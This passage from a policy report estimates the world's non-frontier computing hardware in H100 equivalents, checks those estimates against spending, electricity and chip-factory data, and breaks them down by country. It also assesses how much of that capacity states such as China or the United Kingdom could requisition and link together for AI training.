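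The agreement mainly supports the device counts. At these prices, the money would buy about 1.2 billion phones and 53 million gaming PCs a year, which is close to the shipment figures. The check would not reveal a mistake in the speeds, because they come from the same kinds of ratings as the class estimates. The result is also sensitive to the share spent on gaming PCs. It is 22 million H100e if that share is 5% and 30 million if it is 15%, with spending on other PCs and tablets adjusted to keep the total the same.

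Gaming cards can deliver more computing power per dollar than AI chips, so AI chip prices don't set an upper limit on what a dollar spent on gaming cards can buy. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which works out to 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. The average AI chip sold at the end of that year delivered a little over twice as much per dollar. An RTX 5090 at its launch price of about $2,000 delivers 1.05 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar, more than either.

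Spending on servers can be used to estimate how many are sold, but not how fast they are. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives IDC's figures for the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting servers with GPUs or other accelerators leaves $51.4 billion for ordinary ones. At an average price of nearly $13,000, that is about 4 million servers in the quarter, or 16 million a year. The DIGITIMES forecast for 2026 gives about the same number once accelerated servers are removed.

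Those 16 million servers could have very different speeds. If each had two 40-core Intel CPUs with matrix units, they would add 3.2 million H100e a year. Without matrix units, they would add 0.2 million.

Rising prices have also made spending a poor measure of growth. Revenue from ordinary servers rose 56% in a year, but Stolarski and colleagues found that the number of machines rose only 16.7%. IDC forecasts that revenue from all servers will rise 54% in 2026, while shipments will rise about 12%. Memory prices are part of the reason. They more than doubled in a year, according to Gartner's October forecast, reported in 凤凰网's *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元，AI基础设施和内存涨价是两大推手* (2026). Gartner expects memory to keep pushing up hardware prices through 2027. Repeating the calculation with 2026 spending and 2025 prices would therefore give too high a total.

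### Electricity

Electricity use gives a second check on the number of servers. Large totals are in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours. The calculation has four steps:

1. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, and servers took about 60% of it, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. That is 249 TWh.
2. Accelerated servers used 24% of the servers' electricity, by the IEA's estimate. The other servers used 189 TWh.
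3. The IEA projects growth of 9% a year for these conventional servers, which brings them to about 225 TWh in 2026.
4. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 25.7 gigawatts.

That works out to about 330 watts for each of the 77 million CPU-only servers. The IEA says that a modern server draws about 35% of its rated power when idle. If power rises steadily with load, a server at 40% load draws 61% of its rating. Servers rated at 500 to 650 watts would then average 305 to 397 watts, which implies 65 to 84 million machines. This supports the middle of the estimated range of 50 to 95 million CPU-only servers.

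Newer data give a similar result. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, reports that the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use to 465 TWh by 2030, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. That leaves about 330 TWh for other data centres. If servers took 60% of that, they used about 198 TWh, compared with 206 TWh from the first method.

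This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IEA models electricity use from IDC's shipment data, so an error in those data would affect both the electricity figure and the server count. Meter readings from every large data centre would be an independent test, but they would not show which CPUs the servers have. Depending on whether those CPUs have matrix units, 77 million servers drawing this much power could have anywhere from 1 to 15 million H100e.

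The electricity check is almost useless for consumer devices. The information and communication technology sector used nearly 1,100 TWh in 2024, and user devices and connected equipment accounted for about 40% of that, or 440 TWh, according to Ericsson's *Decrease in ICT’s carbon footprint slows down*. This figure also includes monitors, home routers, surveillance cameras and smart meters, but excludes game consoles.

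Devices spend most of their time idle or switched off, so their yearly electricity use depends more on how people use them than on their peak speed. If the world's 310 million discrete GPUs each ran at 200 watts for an hour a day, they would use 23 TWh a year. Doubling the number of GPUs would add 23 TWh, or 5% of the category's electricity use, which is too little to be noticeable.

Speed per watt also varies within a single machine. The IEA cites a test in which a laptop's NPU drew about 2 watts on an image-recognition task, while the CPU drew 27 and the graphics processor 23 to 51. Even with an exact figure for a laptop's electricity use, it would be hard to tell which unit did the work.

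### Chip factories

Chipmakers print chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Epoch AI estimates how many wafers are made with the two most advanced families of manufacturing process, 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre. It divides the revenue of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by the price of a wafer, then scales the result up to account for other factories. Its quarterly estimates add up to 3.8 million wafers for 2025, up from 2.5 million in 2024.

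The estimate of wafer numbers is fairly good. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are about 8% above those from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The speed of the chips on each wafer varies much more:

| Chips on the wafer | Working chips per wafer | 16-bit speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 50 | 989 | 50 |
| Mid-range gaming GPUs | 200 | 60 | 12 |
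| Laptop processors | 350 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Flagship phone chips | 500 | 4 | 2 |

The numbers of working chips are estimates based on typical chip sizes. Phone and laptop processors add little speed per wafer because CPU cores, camera circuits and other functions also take up space on the chip.

The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 10% of the 2025 wafers, according to Epoch AI, or about 12% in a separate Epoch AI analysis that assumed a longer delay between making a wafer and selling the chip. Either way, about 3.4 million wafers remained for everything else. Makers of graphics cards and gaming laptops needed about 63 million GPUs that year. Those GPUs would take 0.3 million wafers and provide 3.7 million H100e. If phone and laptop processors filled all the other wafers, they would add 6 to 9 million H100e.

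The ceiling is therefore 10 to 12 million H100e a year, about twice the 6 million from the spending check. Real output was lower because the same factories also make server CPUs, modems, network chips and bitcoin miners. The check supports the estimates for recent gaming GPUs and flagship phones. They could still be too low, but probably not by much more than a factor of two.

This check leaves out hardware made on older processes, including most PlayStation 5s and cheap phones. It is also a poor check on servers, because CPUs with matrix units supply more than four-fifths of the server total, and Intel made its first two generations of these in its own factories, on a process outside the 3- and 5-nanometre families.

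The check should become tighter as AI takes more of the wafers. SemiAnalysis expects AI-related chips, including host CPUs and network chips, to use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026. For 2027, it expects AI accelerators alone to use up to 86%, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. At TSMC's late-2025 production rate, a 40% share for other products would be about 640,000 wafers a year, enough for 320 million flagship phone chips if the wafers were used for nothing else.

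### Data that would narrow the range

The next table varies one input at a time between its low and high values, and shows how far the 16-bit total moves.

| Input | Low to high | Change in the total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of discrete GPUs | 200–420 million | 6.7 |
| Average speed of discrete GPUs | 20–40 trillion FLOP/s | 6.3 |
| Average speed of phones and tablets | 0.9–2 trillion FLOP/s | 6.1 |
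| Average speed of integrated graphics | 2–4 trillion FLOP/s | 3.0 |
| Number of CPU-only servers | 50–95 million | 2.9 |
| Share of server CPUs with matrix units | 20–40% | 2.5 |
| Number of phones and tablets | 4.7–6.3 billion | 2.3 |

A count of the graphics processors in all active PCs, by model, would help most, because it would settle the first two rows and the fourth. Microsoft is in a good position to produce one, since Windows identifies a computer's graphics hardware to install the right driver. If the number and average speed of discrete GPUs were each known to within 10%, the range for independent errors would shrink from 22–43 million H100e to about 25–39 million.

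A breakdown of phones in use by processor would be more useful than better sales data, and the companies that run the app stores could provide it. Better sales data would add little because the University of Michigan Center for Sustainable Systems' *Information Technology Factsheet* puts yearly smartphone sales at 1.3 billion, down from a peak of 1.6 billion in 2018 and only 8% above the 1.2 billion assumed here.

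The best new evidence on servers would be a list of CPU models from the largest cloud companies, which own about half of all servers. Outside observation is unlikely to replace such a list. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Those methods can show how much power and cooling a building has, but not whether its CPUs have matrix units, and they cannot find gaming PCs in homes.

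## How the hardware is spread across countries

The United States has about 24% of the world's non-frontier compute and China about 21%, by the estimates below. The gap is much wider for AI chips, where the American stock is five to ten times as large as China's, because cloud companies concentrate those chips in a few countries. Most non-frontier compute is in devices that people own all over the world.

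### Where hardware stands, who owns it and who uses it

A computer can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by customers in a third. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses AI chips in Johor, Malaysia, through the American company Oracle. Those chips would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether hardware is counted by location or by owner. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI data to estimate that cloud companies headquartered in the United States own about 80%. Its estimate of how much Chinese companies rent from these providers ranges from 0.67 million to 9 million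 H100 equivalents, because the providers do not publish the figure.

The difference is smaller for cloud data centres in general. According to Channel Dive, the market-research firm Synergy Research Group found that 55% of hyperscale capacity is in the United States and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 58% of the world's hyperscale capacity.

The estimates below assign hardware to the country where it is located, because a government can most easily take control of hardware on its own territory. For PCs and phones, assigning by owner or user instead would make little difference, since they are usually the same person and live where the device is.

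### Ways to divide a world total

Domestic sales are a starting point for estimating how many PCs, phones and servers a country has, but devices are not always used where they are sold. Used devices cross borders, and large companies often buy through foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia has attributed nearly a fifth of its yearly revenue to Singapore, where it bills many customers but ships few of the chips.

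Trade records have a worse problem, because a few countries make most of the world's electronics. Factories in China made 298 million smartphones in the first quarter of 2026, according to *一季度规上电子信息制造业增加值同比增长13.6%* (2026), a release from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That is about as many as the world buys in a quarter. Subtracting exports does not fix the estimate. China made 345 million phones of all kinds that quarter and exported 165 million, which would leave 180 million for the home market, or 720 million a year. But people in China have about 1.15 billion phones in use, and if each lasts four years, they need only about 290 million new ones a year. China probably exported some of the excess as parts for assembly elsewhere.

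Data-centre capacity and electricity use are better guides to where servers are. China accounted for 25% of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024, according to IEA figures in Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. The IEA put the United States at 45% and Europe at 15%. These shares include AI chips, which raise the American share. Capacity figures can include empty space. Chinese statistics define a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts of equipment, so the 10.85 million racks that the ministry reported for June 2025 could hold equipment drawing 27 gigawatts. China's data centres, including their cooling, drew an average of about 12 gigawatts in 2024.

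Comparing two server counts from earlier sections gives a more direct estimate of the US share. Smith and colleagues estimate that the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, which is 40% of Hintemann and colleagues' middle estimate for the world. The high and low ends of their world estimate give US shares of 29% and 49%.

Supercomputer lists record each machine's country, but owners choose whether to submit their machines. American machines account for 38% of the measured speed on the November 2026 TOP500 list, Chinese machines 12% and Japanese machines 8%. The EU's share is at least 16%. Its largest listed machines, in Germany, Italy and Finland, together reach 2.67 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and each of its other 131 entries must be at least as fast as the last machine on the list, which ServerNews puts at 2.857 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

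China's share shows how unreliable such lists can be. China had 228 machines on the list in November 2019 but only 18 in November 2026, when the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine alone accounts for 93% of China's listed speed. Experts cited by Reuters (2026) say its appearance on the list may reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's standing in AI. If OceanLight and Tianhe-3A, the two large unlisted machines described earlier, reached 69% of their theoretical speed, adding them would raise China's share from 12% to 22%.

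Device ownership surveys are in principle the best source for consumer hardware, but they usually record whether a household has a computer, not which graphics card is in it. Steam's survey does record the card, but the sampling problems described earlier make it a poor basis for estimating national shares.

### Shares by class

The next table gives each country's percentage of the world total. The shares for servers, PCs, phones and consoles are based on estimated 16-bit speed, and those for supercomputers on measured 64-bit speed.

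| | United States | China | EU | Japan | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips | 70–75 | 9–15 | Under 10 | Under 5 | Under 5 | Under 5 |
| Listed supercomputers | 38 | 12 | At least 16 | 8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| CPU-only servers | 40 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Personal computers | 20 | 20 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Phones and tablets | 13 | 26 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Game consoles | 35 | 4 | 22 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
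| Population | 4 | 17 | 5 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.8 |
| Economic output | 26 | 17 | 18 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |

The supercomputer shares for India and the United Kingdom are based on lower bounds in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026), a survey that an AI agent researched and wrote. The shares of economic output come from International Monetary Fund forecasts, as reported in the same survey.

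Countries other than the United States and China have about 15% of the AI chips, 35% of the CPU-only server capacity, and 60% of the capacity in PCs, phones and consoles. Per person, the United States has about 18 times the world average in AI chips, but only about five times in PCs and three times in phones and tablets.

Each country's share of the world's phones is estimated from its number of users. China's internet penetration reached 80.1% at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a report from CCPIT, the country's trade-promotion council. That is about 1.1 billion people, nearly all of whom have a phone. With an allowance for second phones, China has about 24% of the world's phones, compared with 6% for the United States. But perhaps two-thirds of American phones are flagships, compared with a quarter of Chinese ones. Weighting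 by speed and adding tablets brings China's share to 26% and the United States' share to 13%. India has roughly 15% of the world's phones but a much smaller share of their combined speed, because most are cheap models.

The PC shares are estimates based on judgement. Americans buy about a quarter of the world's new PCs but have a smaller share of those in use, because they replace them sooner than most people and some of the old machines go abroad. China buys about a seventh of new PCs, but its very large gaming market gives it a higher share of discrete GPUs than of PCs. US export rules restrict sales of the RTX 4090 and 5090 to China, but this makes little difference to its share because those cards account for only about 5% of the world's discrete GPU capacity. Consoles are spread less evenly than other hardware, because China banned their sale until the mid-2010s and most people there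 play games on phones or PCs instead.

### China's official figures

On 21 April 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at China's industry ministry, announced that the country had 1,882 exaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). One exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A ministry briefing reproduced in GMT8 Press' *In the first quarter, China's digital industry revenue reached 9.5 trillion yuan* gives the precision as 16 bits. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives 1.9 million H100e.

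The South China Morning Post described the announcement as a sign of a possible "dark pool" of computing power. Its report, reprinted by The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compared the 1,882 exaflops with China's total on the TOP500 list, then about 0.3 exaflops. The newspaper acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the ministry's figure uses an AI format and the TOP500 uses a more demanding standard. LineShine was also not yet on the list, and including it lowers the ratio from about 6,000 to about 800.

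The newspaper then estimated that 1,882 exaflops would be roughly 120 to 230 exaflops by the TOP500's standard. It gave no method, but the range matches dividing by 16 and by 8:

- 1,882 ÷ 16 ≈ 118
- 1,882 ÷ 8 ≈ 235

Those are the ratios of 16-bit to 64-bit peak speed for two well-known chips, Nvidia's A100 (16) and AMD's MI300X (8). They poorly represent the chips China has. Nvidia limited the H800 and H20, which it made for the Chinese market, to about 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so the H20's ratio is about 148. Huawei's Ascend chips have no fast 64-bit mode. Applying 64-bit specifications to the Nvidia chips in ChinaTalk's count, described below, gives only about 20 exaflops, nearly half of it from smuggled H100s and H200s. The 120–230 range is therefore probably several times too high. It is also irrelevant to AI training, for which the 16-bit figure is better.

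Official figures have risen rapidly. The ministry's figure for June 2025 comes from 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and the National Data Administration's figure for December comes from CCPIT. The last column assumes 16-bit precision throughout.

| Date | Official figure (exaflops) | Standard racks (millions) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 10.85 | 0.80 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 13.73 | 1.61 |
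| March 2026 | 1,882 | 14.45 | 1.90 |

The doubling in the second half of 2025 is hard to explain with new hardware alone. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an IDC projection of 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. An increase of 0.8 million H100e in six months would also equal almost half of all the AI chips that ChinaTalk found in China, even though legal sales of the H20 had stopped in April. The June and December figures come from different government bodies, so part of the jump may reflect wider coverage.

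Even if the official total is right, almost none of it is non-frontier compute. CAICT divides computing power into general-purpose, intelligent and supercomputing, and describes intelligent computing services as pooling GPUs, NPUs and similar chips. The 1,882 exaflops therefore come mostly from AI chips that sales counts already include. The figure excludes ordinary servers, PCs and phones, so adding it to an estimate of those devices would not uncover any missing non-frontier capacity.

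Regional figures allow a rough estimate of the servers left out. Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, had 88.29 exaflops at the end of 2025, of which 65.51 were intelligent computing (Jiangsu Provincial Government, *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide*, 2026). That leaves 22.8 exaflops for ordinary servers and supercomputers. Jiangsu produces about a tenth of China's economic output. If it has a similar share of these machines, their national total is about 230 exaflops. This is close to the 200 exaflops China would have if it held a quarter of the world's CPU-only server capacity, measured at 32 bits, the precision CAICT uses for servers.

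The check is rough because data centres are not spread in proportion to the economy. Hohhot, a data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia, has more than 125 exaflops of computing power, of which 96% is intelligent computing, according to 廉 (2026). Older national figures from CAICT suggest a larger Chinese share. Its 2021 white paper gives China 135 exaflops, or 31% of its world total for servers and supercomputers. A range of 19–33% for China's share of CPU-only servers covers both that figure and the IEA's.

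### ChinaTalk's count of chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates China's AI compute by adding up chips according to how Chinese companies obtained them, without relying on official totals. It converts the chips to H100e at 8-bit precision.

| Source of the chips | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
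| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Only the hardware in the first three rows is in China, and it totals 1.8 million H100e. That is 9% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts worldwide, while the 2.8 million in all the rows is 14%. This difference helps to explain why estimates of China's share vary. Tao cites Epoch AI figures of about 15% for China and 70% for the United States, a roughly fivefold gap. Tao also cites a RAND estimate that the American lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold.

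Legal imports are the most certain part of the count because the sellers are public companies. The estimate for smuggling is much less certain. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of one alleged plot, and Epoch AI puts the cumulative total at 660,000. Rented chips are the least certain, since ChinaTalk had to guess how many clusters it had not found.

In a second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Corvino estimated that serving users takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously, less than a tenth of the total, so most of the result depends on other assumptions. The two writers did not share their numbers until they had finished, but Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen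 to cancel.

The official figure, 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, is a more useful comparison for the chips inside China. It is about 11% below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. It is reasonable for the official figure to be lower, because ChinaTalk does not subtract broken chips and may count some that have not been installed yet. The agreement suggests that the official total for AI hardware is roughly right, whatever caused its jump during 2025.

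The frontier total leaves out chips from MetaX and similar companies. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese makers other than Huawei account for about 0.2 million H100e.

### Non-frontier compute in three countries

Each country's total for a class of hardware is the world total for that class multiplied by the country's share. Three small classes need separate assumptions. The United States has about 60% of older accelerators and China has 15%. For embedded chips, including those in cars, the United States has 20% and China has 30%. The United Kingdom has about 2% of both older accelerators and embedded chips. Aurora accounts for most of the American supercomputer total, while the Chinese total consists of LineShine and China's unlisted machines.

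The ranges combine the uncertainty in the world totals with the uncertainty in the national shares, using the rule for independent errors. The shares could be off by a factor of 1.25 for the United States, 1.3 for China and 1.4 for the United Kingdom, which has less data available. The world range for the bottom line is 20 to 45 million H100e.

China's non-frontier compute is about 3.5 times as large as the stock of AI chips in the country, compared with about half as large in the United States. A treaty that monitored only AI chips would therefore leave a much larger share of China's total capacity unmonitored than of US capacity, although the two countries would have similar amounts of unmonitored hardware.

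The table gives peak speed at 16 bits, in millions of H100e.

| Class | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 2.8 (1.3–5.0) | 2.8 (1.2–5.1) | 0.5 (0.2–0.9) |
| Phones and tablets | 1.0 (0.5–1.7) | 2.0 (1.1–3.5) | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) |
| CPU-only servers | 2.0 (0.7–4.0) | 1.2 (0.4–2.5) | 0.15 (0.05–0.3) |
| Game consoles | 1.0 (0.7–1.4) | 0.1 (0.1–0.2) | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) |
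| Older accelerators, supercomputers and embedded chips | 0.5 (0.2–1.1) | 0.3 (0.1–1.0) | 0.02 (0.01–0.07) |
| **Total** | **7.3 (4.4–11)** | **6.4 (3.9–10)** | **1.1 (0.6–1.7)** |
| Share of the world total | 24% | 21% | 3% |

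## How much of it one state could take over

China could probably take about 5% of the non-frontier compute on its territory and keep it running for months. That is 310,000 of its 6.4 million H100e, measured at 16-bit peak speed, but after losses from linking so many machines it would be equivalent to about 87,000. The United Kingdom, a middle power, could take about 25,000 of its 1.1 million H100e, or 7,000 after linking losses. Most of the fractions behind these estimates are judgements with wide ranges, because nobody has measured them for any country.

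### Territory and legal power

The national totals count hardware by location, so little of it is outside the government's jurisdiction. In China almost none is, because Chinese companies run most of the data centres. In the United Kingdom, American cloud companies own many of the servers. The government could seize the buildings, but the owners could withdraw passwords and management software from abroad. A reasonable estimate is that 40–90% of British server capacity would still work without the owners' consent.

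China has broad legal powers to take civilian hardware. Article 51 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) lets the state expropriate or requisition equipment from organizations and individuals for mobilization, with compensation for direct losses. A separate National Defense Mobilization Law sets out the procedure. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), the legislature revised that law in August 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on 1 October.

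China's revised law lets governments at county level and above take civilian resources when reserves cannot meet mobilization needs in time, as CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* explains. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) lists only two exemptions, for personal necessities and the assets of care institutions. It adds that telecoms and network-security companies must support mobilization. The draft legislators considered in April, *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), exempts what individuals and households need for daily life. That probably covers a phone but not a gaming graphics card, though the draft does not mention computers.

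The state must decide to mobilize before it can use these powers, but it doesn't have to be at war. Thorne (2024), in *China’s National Defense Mobilization System*, told a US congressional commission that the system also covers other emergencies. The revised law covers threats to China's "development interests", and some experts cited in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* think the state could use it against foreign companies in China too.

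American law is narrower. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally included a power to requisition property, but that part lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to Nicastro (2024). Title I, the most relevant part here, lets the president make companies put government defence contracts first and lets the government allocate scarce materials and services, as Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. The government could probably use Title I to get computing power from a cloud company ahead of other customers, but not to take people's gaming PCs.

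Even Title I may no longer be in force, because most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend those powers by five years but limit when a president could use Title I. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the government was still directing money to energy projects under the Act in October, but that doesn't show whether Congress renewed Title I.

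The British government can requisition property under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, with or without compensation. Emergency regulations made under the Act lapse after 30 days, so for a training run lasting several months, the government would have to renew them repeatedly, each time with Parliament's approval.

Even with a legal right to take hardware, officials must be able to find it. Domino Theory cites a report by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology which found that China's drone industry could meet just 60% of the country's wartime needs, although China has roughly 70% of the world's capacity to make drones, mainly because civilian firms were hard to mobilize. Collecting tens of millions of graphics cards from homes would be much harder. China might manage to take 80–100% of its servers, older accelerators and supercomputers if nobody else needed them, but only 5–50%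 of its PC capacity.

### What people lent in 2020

Folding@home showed during the COVID-19 pandemic how quickly people can pool computers without being forced to. The project simulates how proteins move, using computers lent by volunteers. It grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*). More than 400,000 of those devices joined within two weeks (Folding@home, *2020 in review and happy new year 2021*).

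At its peak, Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores working at once, with an estimated combined speed of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That was five times the peak speed of Summit, then the world's fastest conventional supercomputer. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the devices active in a three-day window and assumed a low speed for each. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) gave a higher figure of 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days.

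Neither figure converts directly to H100e, because Folding@home reports GPU speeds in terms of the operations an ordinary processor would need for the same work. Without that adjustment, the GPUs and CPUs come to about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 540 H100e at 16 bits. Even if every device had been as fast as the 2013 and 2014 models that Zimmerman and colleagues give for comparison, the total would have been about 1,600 H100e. The 280,000 GPUs equal less than 0.1% of the 310 million discrete GPUs in use today. Volunteers alone would therefore supply very little computing power, even for a popular cause.

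The US government and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium within a week, without formal legal agreements, to pool supercomputers and cloud systems (*The COVID-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*, 2022). The first project started on 26 March 2020, two days after the first proposal arrived. Within several months the consortium had grown from about 300 to more than 600 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), with 43 members and over 50,000 GPUs. If those GPUs were as fast as Summit's V100s, together they provided about 6,300 H100e at 16 bits.

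Other countries contributed too. Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, joined the consortium in 2020 (Nextgov, *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, 2020). A group of British university machines added 20 petaflops (UKRI, *How high performance computing’s power helped fight COVID-19*), about 3% of the consortium's eventual total.

The consortium is good evidence that owners can make research computers available quickly. It supported more than 115 projects, and new users typically got access a day or two after a committee matched them to a machine. But the machines did not work together on one task. The organizers also had no common accounting system and could support only work that researchers would publish openly.

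Folding@home avoided the problem of making computers work together by dividing a protein simulation into pieces that run independently. A volunteer's computer contacts the project only at the start and end of each piece, which can take from tens of minutes to a few days. Training a single model requires much more frequent communication.

### Capacity that others need

The world's servers run at about 40% of full load on average, but hospitals, banks and telecoms companies need much of the unused capacity as a reserve. A state could probably take 10–50% of server capacity for months, with a central estimate of 25%. Taking 10% would cause little disruption, while taking 50% would mean shutting down services that many people use.

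China's planners recognize this problem. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman cites a Chinese article on whether the state could keep mobilizing resources in a long war without setting off wider economic and social risks. Under the April draft, the government must also return requisitioned property in its original working condition and pay compensation for anything it cannot repair.

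Research supercomputers are easier to spare, as the consortium showed, because most scientific work can wait, but many older accelerators still serve paying customers. One state could take over an estimated 30–80% of the two classes together. The range for PCs is similar, because people can stop playing games for a few months but offices and design studios cannot stop working.

### Memory and connections

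Most servers have plenty of memory, so their main limit is the network. Small company server rooms may have slow links, and some machines are too old to be worth including. About 50–90% of server capacity would be usable for a large training run, compared with 60–95% for older accelerators and supercomputers.

In PCs, only discrete GPUs are worth counting, and they provide about two-thirds of PC capacity. Cards with at least 12 gigabytes of memory provide perhaps half of that, or a third of all PC capacity. Poor connections and unsuitable machines reduce the share to about 30%, with a range of 10–50%.

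The count from here on excludes phones, consoles and embedded chips. Phones have too little free memory and overheat, and Chinese law probably exempts them from requisition as necessities. Consoles normally run only approved software, and the companies that control them are Japanese and American. Taking 1% of China's phone and tablet capacity would add 20,000 H100e at peak speed, but almost none of it would help train a large model.

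### Losses from linking many machines

In the usual way of training on many machines, each one processes different text and then shares its corrections to the model with the others. Suppose that 10,000 gaming cards in people's homes each hold a copy of a model with 1 billion parameters:

1. A card that sustains 12 trillion FLOP/s processes about 2,000 tokens a second, at six operations per parameter per token.
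2. Together, the cards process 20 million tokens a second. If the model needs an update every 16 million tokens, they finish each batch in 0.8 seconds.
3. Each card then has to send its corrections, which take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits. At a home upload speed of 20 megabits a second, that takes 800 seconds.

The cards would therefore be computing for about 0.1% of the time. Over a 25-gigabit data-centre link, the same transfer would take 0.64 seconds.

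Fast links do not solve the problem for servers, because there would be so many servers. China might take 190,000 H100e from its servers, which would involve about 3 million machines. Together they could process 16 million tokens in about 2 milliseconds and would then wait for the network. Training methods that exchange corrections only every few hundred steps would recover much of the lost time, but the model would learn less from each token. Slow and broken machines cause further losses, because the others have to wait or continue without them.

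Servers working together would keep 10–60% of the speed they could sustain separately, with a central estimate of 30%. Older accelerators and supercomputers would keep 40–80%, because they are fewer and often already have fast links. Gaming cards would keep about 1% if they stayed in homes and perhaps 50% if the state moved them into large buildings, with a central estimate of 10%.

### Buying gaming cards instead of taking them

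IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers how many gaming cards China could buy and install in data centres. Buying new cards avoids several of the losses above, because nobody else is using the cards and they can go straight into one building. IAPS simulated three scenarios up to 2035:

| Scenario | How China gets the cards | How IAPS judges it |
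|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept low enough not to provoke stricter export controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and the rules for gaming cards stay much the same |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the US would probably respond, so an upper limit |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | The result of tighter rules and better enforcement |

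A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. A million RTX 5090s would have the peak 16-bit speed of 210,000 H100s. Better policy and enforcement could cut the number of cards to roughly a third.

IAPS estimates that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035. It attributes the gap mainly to gaming cards' lower peak speed and memory bandwidth, which suggests that linking the cards together causes only a modest loss of performance when they share a building. Drivers, the shape of the cards and the lack of technical support would also cause problems, but IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

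IAPS concludes that China could use such a stockpile of gaming cards to quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and within five years to match the compute that IAPS then expected for GPT-5. The stockpile would not keep pace with the compute used for frontier models, and would probably provide at most about a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips. China would therefore have little reason to build one unless its chip industry struggled. A treaty that restricted the production and use of AI chips could make gaming cards more attractive.

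### The reduction for China and the United Kingdom

The next table gives the central estimate for each step in China, with ranges in brackets. Jurisdiction removes almost nothing in China, so the available share is the product of the first three rows.

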